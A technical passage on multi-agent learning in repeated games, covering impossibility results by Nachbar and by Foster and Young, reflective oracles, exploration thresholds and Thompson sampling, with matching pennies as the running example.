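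Nachbar showed in 1997 that for many games no set of strategies can have all the properties one would want. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarise the conflicting properties as follows:

- the players learn to predict one another
- the set contains simple variations of its members, such as the same strategy with the actions swapped
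- for every strategy in the set that randomises, there is a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the first gives more than some minimum probability
- each player always has a nearly best response in the set.

Matching pennies gives an idea of why. Suppose the player who wants the coins to match follows a deterministic strategy. The opponent can use a simple variation of that strategy, which works out what the first player is about to do and does the opposite. This variation is also deterministic, so the first player should learn to predict it and start winning, but the first player loses every round by construction. The result assumes that no player has a dominant action, so it doesn't cover the running game with simultaneous moves.

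Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, found that in some games, players who are uncertain about one another's payoffs can't learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. When a player acts on a prediction about its opponent, the opponent notices and changes its behaviour, so the prediction fails.

Wyeth and colleagues explain the result using matching pennies with a small random amount added to each payoff. A rational player randomises only if both actions are worth exactly the same to it, which has probability zero with these payoffs, so neither player randomises. If they could predict each other, the losing player would switch.

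### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues avoid these obstacles with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability above some number. The program can query the oracle too, even about itself, which could create a paradox. For example, a program could query which output it is more likely to give and then give the other one. The oracle may answer at random when the probability exactly equals the number in the question, so it answers this program with a coin toss. The program then gives each output half the time, which is the case where a random answer is allowed.

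Players with access to the same oracle can reason about one another in the same way without circularity. Each asks the oracle which of its actions is worth more. When two actions are worth the same, the oracle can randomise in the proportions that keep the other player indifferent too, as in the mixed equilibrium of matching pennies.

The resulting set of strategies includes every strategy a computer could follow and optimal strategies for players who are uncertain which strategy in the set they face. Nachbar's result does not apply to this set because it lacks the third property on the list. Foster and Young's result does not apply because the set is countable, which rules out adding arbitrary real numbers to the payoffs.

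The 2016 paper presented convergence in known repeated games as an immediate consequence of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Wyeth and colleagues say it did not fully state or prove this result. They prove it, and find that players don't need to know that the others are Bayesian, although the 2016 paper had claimed they do.

No computer can implement a reflective oracle exactly. Leike and colleagues prove that one of them is *limit computable*, meaning a program can produce guesses that converge to the right answer, but nobody can tell how close the current guess is. Wyeth and colleagues also concede that it is hard to justify assuming that all players share the same oracle. They speculate that the assumption might be reasonable for members of a common culture. The theorem guarantees that play converges but puts no limit on how long that takes, so I don't think the proof alone shows that the result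 applies in practice.

### Experimenting on purpose

An S that plans ahead has a reason to try Down even if it expects to lose by it. Suppose S has seen F answer Up with Left, *n* rounds remain, and S thinks with probability *r* that F would answer Down with Right. If it tries Down and is right, it can get 3 in every remaining round. If it is wrong, it gets 1 once and 2 from then on. Trying Down is worth it when

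3*nr* + (2*n* − 1)(1 − *r*) > 2*n*, which simplifies to *r* > 1/(*n* + 1).

With one round left, the threshold is 1/2, as in a single game. With 100 rounds left, S should try Down even if it believes there is only a 1% chance that F will adapt.

S loses more by testing if F is slow to respond. If F starts to answer Right only after it has seen Down in *k* earlier rounds, S has to play Down *k* + 1 times to learn anything, and the threshold rises to (*k* + 1)/(*n* − *k* + 1). For *k* = 10 and *n* = 100, the threshold is about 12%. If S gives up after five rounds, it takes the loss from those rounds and may wrongly conclude that F is a device.

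None of this affects an S that is certain of its belief model, because *r* is then zero. Halpern and colleagues consider an agent that is certain but suspects that its picture of the world is incomplete. The agent assigns each action some probability ξ of revealing something it can't foresee, and assigns a value *v* to such a discovery. Suppose 100 rounds remain. Always playing Up is worth 200 to S, and trying Down once is worth 199 if nothing surprising happens. If S guesses that *v* is 300, it should try Down when ξ is above 1/101. S has no real basis for estimating ξ or *v*, because it doesn't know what it might discover.

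An agent may never correct a wrong belief if testing it looks too dangerous. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesian players of matching pennies who don't know what game they are in. Each is almost sure that departing from its routine would mean getting nothing forever. One repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads. The second player wins only a third of the time and could win every round by playing the opposite of the first player's pattern, but it never tries. Both players have a grain of truth, meaning they give the truth some positive probability, but their play still doesn't approach an equilibrium.

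A method called Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The player picks a hypothesis at random, with probabilities given by its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. In the running example, if S believes there is a 1% chance that F adapts and picks once per round, it will take about 100 rounds on average to try Down. S then learns from F's response whether F adapts.

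Leike and colleagues prove that if all players use this method with a shared reflective oracle, the probability that each one's strategy is nearly a best response approaches 1, even if they don't know the game at first. The players generally don't learn what would have happened in situations that never arise. The result also doesn't determine which equilibrium they reach. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that two such players may defect forever in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because that is also an equilibrium.
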